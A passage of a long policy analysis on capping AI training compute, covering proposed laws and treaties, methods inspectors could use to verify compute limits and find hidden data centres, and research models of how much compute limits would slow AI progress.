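In the US Congress, the closest proposal to a cap is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects that the definitions would cover AI that people already use. Another weakness, which MIRI tried to avoid, is that a developer can't be sure before training which traits a model will have. Like the moratorium bill, the act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

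Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but wants the government to be able to stop individual training runs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A training cap would not limit this use, because a finished model doing research uses inference compute. Anthropic has adopted a weaker version as an experiment, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

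Companies have a legal reason to prefer a government rule to a pact among themselves. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, chatbot subscribers sued all four companies, claiming that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. A cap set by law would largely avoid this problem, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

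Two other initiatives are often mentioned alongside these plans, but neither sets a FLOP limit. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which requires a limit on the size of training runs.

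### The case against a cap, and the replies

A lower cap would sacrifice more of AI's benefits. MIRI's would sacrifice far more than Aguirre's, because it would freeze general-purpose models at roughly their present level. Aguirre argues that society has barely begun to use existing AI, and that narrow systems can deliver much of what people want from more general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so it would fall below even MIRI's monitoring level. Aguirre accepts that some cures would come later and calls this a real loss, but he thinks humanity can get the benefits of superintelligence once it is safe, whereas it could not undo a catastrophe. His argument is persuasive if the danger is large and waiting reduces it, but much less so to someone who is ill now or who thinks the danger is small.

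Critics also fear what governments would do with the power to enforce a cap. MIRI's draft would let them track chips, read training code and monitor researchers, all of which would be useful to an authoritarian state. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that without a treaty, control of superintelligence might rest with one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. But the international safeguards in their draft are weak. The Council is supposed to review each use of force, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself. Aguirre's plan is less intrusive because it covers fewer, larger clusters and would collect data only on how much computing the chips do. He concedes that it still resembles nationalisation of computing power, but he prefers that to governments taking over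 the most powerful AI itself.

Scher and colleagues themselves dislike the research ban and say such bans are normally a bad idea. They point to American law on nuclear secrets, which since 1946 has treated some information as restricted from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. The law's constitutional basis is still uncertain. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The failed attempt to restrict RSA encryption is a closer parallel to AI, because that knowledge was also mathematical and useful to ordinary businesses. But the number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier work.

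The United States and China may refuse to sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that neither is worried enough to sign today, so they outline a gradual route that starts with a joint declaration and moves on to yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would follow only after the two countries had tested ways to check compliance. Aguirre argues that neither side can win the race, since the loser would have strong reason to attack before the winner finished, and the winner might not control what it had built. Washington and Moscow reached a similar conclusion about nuclear war and then agreed to reduce their arsenals.

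Even governments that accepted that argument would find the terms difficult. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would give up its roughly sevenfold compute advantage over China. China would have to accept limits on chip research while its chips are well behind Nvidia's. A higher cap with no research ban would be easier for both to sign, but algorithmic progress would weaken it sooner.

The charge of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself, applies more to licensing than to a flat cap. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about Amodei's plan. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, a commentary on earlier Anthropic proposals, argues that the company already pays for lawyers, evaluators and safety teams, so a law requiring them would mostly burden its smaller rivals. A flat cap affects the biggest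 spenders first, and Aguirre thinks it would help start-ups by pushing the industry towards smaller, more specialised systems. But a low cap could also entrench incumbents. MIRI's draft would let companies keep selling models they had already trained above 10^24 FLOP, while nobody else could train a competitor. Older models with published weights would provide some competition, but the owners of the best closed models would gain most.

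### Regulation with allies instead of a ban

Haydn Belfield proposes an alternative in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Countries would first regulate large training runs at home, requiring risk assessments and approval before training or release. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check that each country's rules met a common standard. Only countries that passed could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could then carry out the largest training runs in a joint public-private project.

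Belfield's plan is more realistic to start than a treaty between Washington and Beijing, because the chip supply chain runs mostly through the United States and its allies, and reporting laws and export controls already exist. It also gives other countries a reason to adopt safety rules without threatening to bomb them. But it allows frontier training to continue, so it is safe only if regulators can recognise a dangerous run and developers can make the others safe. Scher and colleagues reject regulation and joint projects for that reason, arguing that nobody in a company, regulator or international agency yet knows how to make a superintelligence share human values. If they are right, an allied project would create the same danger, even if it were better managed. If safety methods can keep up with AI abilities, the plan would provide much of the protection of a treaty while giving up far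 less. China might still see an allied project as an attempt to win the race, which would make a later treaty harder to negotiate.

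## Could inspectors tell whether the limits were being kept?

Inspectors could check limits on very large data centres today if governments let them in. They could not reliably find a hidden site with a thousand chips, and they have few proven ways to check what any chip has computed. Limits on electricity are therefore much easier to verify than limits on training, and high limits are easier to verify than low ones.

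No reporting law in force includes an independent technical check on the compute a developer declares. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility survey from April 2026, found that the EU's rules and the revoked US executive order relied on companies' own figures. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, but developers also write those themselves.

Inspectors need different information for each rule. For an energy cap, they need to know how much electricity a site uses. For an export control, they need to know where the chips are and who uses them. A limit on training is the hardest to check because inspectors need to know what the chips did. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international limit into three tasks: watching the known sites, making sure new chips go only to those sites, and finding any capacity that is still hidden.

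| Method | What it could establish | What it needs from the inspected state | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site holds, and whether any leave | Entry to the site | Usable now |
| Power meters | Energy use, and a rough ceiling on compute | Entry, or the utility's records | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' records | Who used how many chip-hours | A law that opens the records | Usable now |
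| Network taps and re-running work | Whether declared work matches actual work | Devices on site and a neutral computer for checking samples | Small pilot |
| Meters built into chips | FLOP done by each chip | New chips or added hardware | Design |
| Chip register | Who holds each chip | Reports from factories and owners | Needs some engineering |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Chips that answer test signals | Needs some engineering |
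| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 MW | Nothing | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Access to staff, and protection for those who speak | Usable now, effect uncertain |

### Watching known sites

The simplest method is for inspectors to visit a site, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this could start immediately if inspectors had access. The chip count shows the maximum compute the site could provide, but any large site has enough chips to break a training limit, so inspectors also need evidence of how the operator used them.

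A power meter gives some of that evidence. A site that drew little power all year can't have kept its chips busy, so a low reading limits how much computing it could have done. But a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run, and the April 2026 survey found no published measurement of how often power readings lead to other work being mistaken for training. A meter is therefore enough to enforce an energy cap, but it gives only an early indication of whether a site has broken a limit on training.

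Cloud companies already log which chips each customer uses, for how long and with what network links, because they bill for it. In one set of tests, software that analysed such data, along with power use and chip activity, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those customers weren't trying to avoid detection, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who were. Even so, these records would be the cheapest way to check today's reporting laws. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a regulator could compare their declarations with their suppliers' bills. Google mostly uses its own chips, so no outside supplier's records could confirm its figures.

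Researchers propose "compute accounting" for a treaty between rivals. The operator declares every job its chips ran, inspectors verify a sample, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. Inspectors could verify a declared job by re-running part of it and comparing the results. Both sides would have to trust the computer used for the re-run, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

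Small errors in the accounts matter a great deal at large sites. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their work and publish how much compute goes to research that makes AI more capable. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Suppose inspectors could account for all but 6% of a site's work over a year, and the rest went into one training run:

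- At the 100 MW site from the earlier example, which can do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, the missing 6% would be about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.
- At a site the size of Colossus 2, it would be about 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Inspectors could therefore just about verify a cap of 10^27 FLOP at Colossus 2, but not one of 10^25. The missing 6% of its compute would also be more than six times what a secret site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could produce in a year. So, at least under a high cap, accounting precisely for compute at the largest known sites may matter more than searching better for small hidden ones.

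Several teams are trying to make the accounts more precise without exposing company secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable entering or leaving a cluster. Each tap would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the two sides would not have to trust any of the same digital equipment. The facility would give the auditor only an answer in a format agreed in advance.

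These systems are still small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running work on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out plans to test which combinations of checks survive attack, and at what cost. The tests will also need to measure false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed fingerprint check could mean cheating, a random hardware error or a bug in the checking software. A treaty could collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but it would deter little if cheats could always blame a fault.

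Meters inside the chips could in principle give the most precise figures. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to stop an owner from misleading an inspector. One proposed security design would take up less than 1% of the chip, but the April survey cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into wide use. Scher and Thiergart describe a faster option, a tamper-resistant processor that technicians could attach to existing chips. They thought one version could be ready to install in under two years.

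Cryptographic proofs have advanced further for inference than for training. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. In a test on a model with 400 billion parameters, a proven reply took about 72 times as much GPU time as an ordinary one. Proving one reply in a thousand would add only about 7% to a site's inference work. But such a proof doesn't rule out other work on the same chips, so it can't show that no training took place.

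Inspectors can also limit what chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger flows of data needed for training across sets. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The method fits a treaty that freezes training but lets people keep using existing models.

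If none of these checks gives enough assurance, the operator can switch the chips off, which inspectors can easily confirm. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let operators switch the sites back on. That seems right, and it implies that the immature technology makes a pause expensive more than it prevents verification.

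*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks that could eventually reinforce each other. Three use technology: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The human layers need little preparation, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

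Governments may also refuse access that inspectors need. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also act as spies. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. AI clusters pose a similar problem because one site may serve companies, researchers and the military. Data that shows a run stayed below a limit could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Better analysis makes this problem worse because it helps inspectors infer secrets as well as find violations.

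### Tracking new chips

If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when a treaty began. This is realistic because there are few chipmakers. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips with features below 14 nanometres, and far fewer make the leading AI chips.

A register would identify each chip and record when it is sold, moved or destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. It would need access to factories, reports from owners and spot checks that the chips are where the register lists them. No such register exists for AI chips. Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary very widely, which gives some idea of how many chips exporters and officials lose track of without one.

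Location checks could fill part of that gap. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. The April survey cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, for less than $1 million in total over several years, and says that the H100 already has security features that could support the method. Location checks are better at identifying a country than a building, and might not reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor, across the strait. They also work only if the key that proves the chip's identity stays secret.

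Congress may soon require location checks for advanced chips. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the Chip Security Act as introduced in 2025, which would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification before these chips are exported. Eastland reports that the bill changed little on its way into the defence package. The rule would also apply to re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but not to chips that stay with their present owners. A location check would help enforce export controls, but it wouldn't show how much training a chip had done or who was renting it.

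Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends "Plan A", a proposal to register and inspect chip factories, buyers and data centres so that the United States and China each know where all the chips are. Critics called the plan a "global panopticon". The essay replies that America already regulates medicines such as Xanax this way, and that a month's supply costs only $14. The comparison is fair for factories and large cloud companies, which are few and already keep detailed records. It works less well for the plan's software, which would eventually let either government halt the chips. Most countries import their AI chips, and few would want a foreign power to be able to switch off their data centres.

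### Finding hidden sites

The best evidence on detection comes from researchers using public information. Epoch AI's records cover about 20.2 million AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate from these records that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but had located sites holding only 15% of the total. About 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million belonged to Chinese companies that Epoch AI didn't identify individually, and the rest belonged to smaller firms and unknown buyers.

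Coverage has improved since then. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database of sites covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Part of the increase may come from measuring capacity instead of counting chips, since large new sites have faster chips. Epoch AI looks mainly for the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and often misses those below 100 MW, so the capacity missing from its database isn't necessarily hidden.

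A government could quickly learn more by asking the companies that own the chips. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But ownership records don't show where chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, and leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China.

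Analysts can find a site from above by looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. They can also estimate its power from the number and size of the cooling fans. Where Epoch AI had another figure for a site's power, the fan-based estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. An outsider could therefore probably detect a site that used twice its permitted power, but not one that was 10% over. Building permits make the estimates more reliable, but many countries don't publish the permits.

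Satellite detection gets much harder below about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that size, a data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with under about 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Joshua Clymer built a classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, Koopmanschap and Barten report. Those four ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the test provides little evidence about sites between 3 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure is based on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

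Electricity records are less useful for finding smaller sites because more ordinary customers use a similar amount. Data centres run day and night, so their demand is unusually flat, but so is the demand of smelters, cold stores and hospitals. Worldwide, there may be 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of them very large. Inspectors could visit all of these. A 100 kW site would resemble millions of American businesses in its electricity use. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of customers, it would produce about ten false leads among 1,000 large users, but 10,000 among a million small ones.

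The next table shows what inspectors could observe at each site and how long the site would take to reach the lowest and highest proposed caps. It uses the earlier assumptions of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent and 40% utilisation.

| Site | Cooling equipment | Other places with similar equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings | 3 days | 8 years |
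| 1,000 (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 (0.1 MW) | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | 290 days | About 800 years |

A single site too small for satellites to find could not realistically exceed a 10^27 FLOP cap. It could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's proposed treaty within days or weeks, so enforcing that treaty would depend on chip tracking, informants and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty could start with the sites inspectors can find. Countries might declare all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 within the following 30 days, then smaller ones as intelligence agencies improved their methods.

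These detection figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They estimate that roughly a million chips worldwide have no traceable owner, which puts a loose upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Seismic or acoustic sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but only from nearby, so inspectors would need a tip first. Whistleblowers and spies have more chances to expose large projects, because many people have to build and run them.

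### When less compute is enough, or many sites share the work

Smaller sites will matter more as algorithms improve. At the slowest estimate given earlier, threefold a year, in about two years a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could do what takes 10,000 today. If chips also did 40% more work per watt each year, the power needed for a given ability would fall about 4.2-fold a year, and a task that needs a 10 MW site now would need only 1 MW after about 19 months. A regulator who kept lowering a cap to match would soon have to find sites that look like supermarkets in satellite images. Tracking new chips would still help, but a hidden stock of old chips would become more useful each year even if it never grew.

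Developers can also divide training among many sites. New methods need far less communication between chips, and start-ups have used them to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether these methods can work for the much larger models at the frontier. If they do, a size limit for each site would miss a large run, and no single cloud company's records would show all of it. Regulators would need providers in different countries to share information about their customers, which no current law requires.

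Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments to track chips, not just look for data centres, and to consider monitoring sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Few universities or ordinary businesses own that many, but inspectors would have more sites to monitor, so enforcement would be more expensive. A ban on research into better training methods, as in MIRI's draft, would slow this trend, but it would need its own inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods for checking compliance with such a ban, including ways to find secret projects, monitor high-risk organisations and check how they use declared chips. It ranks these methods using an informal assessment of costs and benefits, not trials.

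## How much would less compute slow AI progress?

In the most explicit model of the question, halving the growth rate of a developer's research compute would roughly halve its rate of progress. A cap on training runs alone would slow progress less, because the developer could keep looking for better methods. How much less depends on how much compute that search needs, a point researchers dispute, and on how much of the work AI can now do itself.

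Less compute slows progress in two ways. Developers train smaller models. They also run fewer experiments, so they find fewer methods that get more ability out of each FLOP. A training cap mainly restricts final training runs, whereas an energy cap or a shortage of chips also restricts experiments, which use most of a developer's research compute.

### A model that ties progress to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by the "time horizon", a metric from the research group METR. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023 and GPT-5 had one of about three hours in August 2025. The horizon doubled roughly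 every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

The model starts from two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods multiply the effect of each FLOP. F converts effective compute, A × C, into a time horizon. A higher λ means extra experiments speed up discovery more, and a higher β means improvements get harder to find as methods get better.

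If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually does too, at λ/β times that rate. Combining the two equations then gives:

growth of time horizon = s × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and methods stay the same. Time horizons and research compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so s must have been roughly constant. If training and experiments also keep their shares of research compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to research compute's. These growth rates are on a log scale, so if compute grows fourfold a year, halving its growth rate makes it grow twofold a year.

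The same equation shows how much each kind of compute contributes. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. OpenAI's research compute grew 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as its time horizon, so λ/β is close to 1 and the two terms in the brackets are about equal. A cap that stopped training runs from growing but did not limit experiments would therefore roughly halve the pace of progress.

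A freeze on all research compute would do more, though it wouldn't stop progress at once. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency (A) have each been growing threefold a year, and β is 1, so that a constant level of experimenting adds the same amount to A every year. Effective compute would rise 2.1-fold in the first year of the freeze and 1.5-fold in the second, instead of ninefold each year.

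### From a two-day task to a month-long one

According to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, at about 16 hours, or two working days. A working month, about 167 hours, is 3.4 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach it in about 24 months. If compute grew half as fast, each doubling would take 14 months, and AI would reach it in about 47 months.

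The seven-month figure is out of date. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised estimates, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2025, or about tenfold growth a year. The table repeats the calculation with this shorter doubling time. Its last row uses the earlier estimate that a worldwide freeze on AI's electricity would cut yearly growth in compute from 2.6-fold to 1.4-fold.

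| Growth of research compute | Doubling time, older trend | 16 hours to a working month | Doubling time, newer trend | 16 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 months | 24 months | 3.5 months | 12 months |
| Halved | 14 months | 47 months | 7 months | 24 months |
| Worldwide electricity freeze | 20 months | 67 months | 10 months | 34 months |

If progress follows the newer trend, the same limit on compute delays it by half as much time. The starting point is also uncertain. Lee reports that METR's estimate of the time horizon for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Mythos could do nearly all of METR's tasks at least half the time, so the test could hardly measure a stronger model. As Marcus points out, a 50% success rate is also a low standard for real work. The horizons at 80% are much shorter.

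Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow because larger clusters take longer to plan and build. If they are right, some of this delay would happen without any regulation, and a cap would cause less delay than a comparison with the past trend suggests.

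### How well does the model fit?

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing AI models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share methods and differ mainly in training compute. Across 30 data points and about a 10,000-fold range of compute, after adjusting for differences between families and tests, a single slope explained most of the remaining variation in time horizon (an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit). Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size differed across sizes. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949.

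The fit is good, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other tests, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models. The comparison supports the claim that more training compute lengthens the time horizon. It doesn't cover experiments, so it doesn't support the claim that experimental compute is what limits the discovery of better methods.

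The recent halving of the doubling time is another problem for the model. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, only a little faster than the research compute in the model's data, so the doubling time should not have halved if compute growth alone set the pace. Reasoning training probably explains part of the change, though one of the four measures of progress in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* showed no acceleration. A proportional rule may therefore work while methods improve steadily but fail when a new kind of training appears.

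### Can researchers find better methods with little compute?

Many of the methods behind today's models took very little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. All of them concern pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the experiments described in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

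The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. The 100 MW site in the earlier example does that much arithmetic in a second. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP, because they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics and checking them didn't require training a full model. Some still needed many chips. ZeRO, which spreads one model's training across a cluster, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

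Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting researchers to the speed of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries either. Barnett works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. That is twice the speed allowed under the eight-H100 cap, which helps explain why the draft also restricts research.

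The method could understate or overstate how much a cap would slow progress. It counts only published experiments, so it omits the failed attempts and early trials that led to them, later work to confirm that an idea held up in larger models, and anything that closed developers kept secret. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. Because the caps are on a log scale, a twofold error in the compute estimates would change the result little, but omitting failed experiments could easily cause a larger error.

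A cap at a given level might also matter more in future. Among innovations that used a significant number of FLOP, the number used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in this group would take 10^24 FLOP in 2028 and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. But the trend may be partly due to researchers using whatever compute they have. Barnett found that experiments on faster hardware also tended to use more total compute, so the amount researchers need may be growing more slowly than the amount they use.

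### Do better methods pay off only at large scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reach a nearly opposite conclusion about limits on compute. They tried to account for an influential estimate that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, improved efficiency only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to less than 100-fold.

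They found most of the missing gain by training both designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. They extrapolated that pattern to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical compute budget for 2023:

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Does it grow with scale? |
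|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6-fold | Little or not at all |
| Combined | About 3,360-fold | |

The two gains that grow with scale make up 88% of the total in log terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the whole period's progress might be only 20-fold. Much of the apparently steady progress in methods would then come from using a few good methods with ever more compute. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially.

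They extrapolate far beyond their experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3, by comparison, has 37 billion active parameters. Better settings for the LSTM at larger sizes might shrink the gap between it and the transformer. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate and excludes reasoning training and other innovations since 2023.

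Barnett mostly measures the compute needed to develop a method, whereas Gundlach and colleagues mostly measure the scale at which it brings a benefit. The transformer fits both accounts, since a small team developed it on eight chips and its advantage grew as others trained much larger models. A cap on the largest training runs could leave researchers free to develop the next such design while preventing anyone from getting its full benefit.

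They do conflict over whether researchers could recognise a good method without a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues think that some methods may look modest, or even harmful, in small experiments and show their value only in large ones. For example, researchers initially got the balance between model size and data wrong, partly because they relied on small models. Barnett's list can't settle this, because it contains only methods that developers had already chosen for large models, and choosing them may have taken much more compute than inventing them. Adopting methods that others have already chosen therefore takes little compute, but it is harder to judge how much is needed to discover new ones at the frontier.

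Other evidence suggests that small-scale progress can be fast. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on the same hardware. They cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in roughly two years, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This took 82 separate improvements, and two leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. However, a method tuned to one small model may not help a large one.

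### What changes when AI does the research?

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that experimental compute is the only limit on finding better methods. In an appendix, they add researchers' labour as a second limit. If the two matter equally and labour keeps growing at its old rate, halving the growth of compute slows progress by about 38%, instead of 50% in the main model. AI agents could make research labour grow much faster than it used to, which would further weaken the effect of a cap.

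In the extreme case, AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration and work out when it would occur. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- The return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year.
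- The response of ability to better methods, about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency.
- The gain in research productivity from each additional index point.

The last number would therefore have to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.6, so progress would still slow if compute stopped growing. They think the number has been rising, and they describe the whole calculation as very rough.

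The estimate is rough enough that using a different published figure for efficiency growth reverses the answer. The paper assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year, based on pretraining alone, but it also cites an estimate of tenfold growth when later stages of training are included. Using the tenfold figure, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the current 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

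Those agents also need chips. Under a limit on total compute, a developer would have to choose between running more AI researchers and giving each one more compute for experiments. If more researchers can't easily make up for less experiment compute, progress would slow even with very capable AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that attempts to measure how well one substitutes for the other have been inconclusive. A training cap would not force that choice, because it doesn't limit inference or small experiments.

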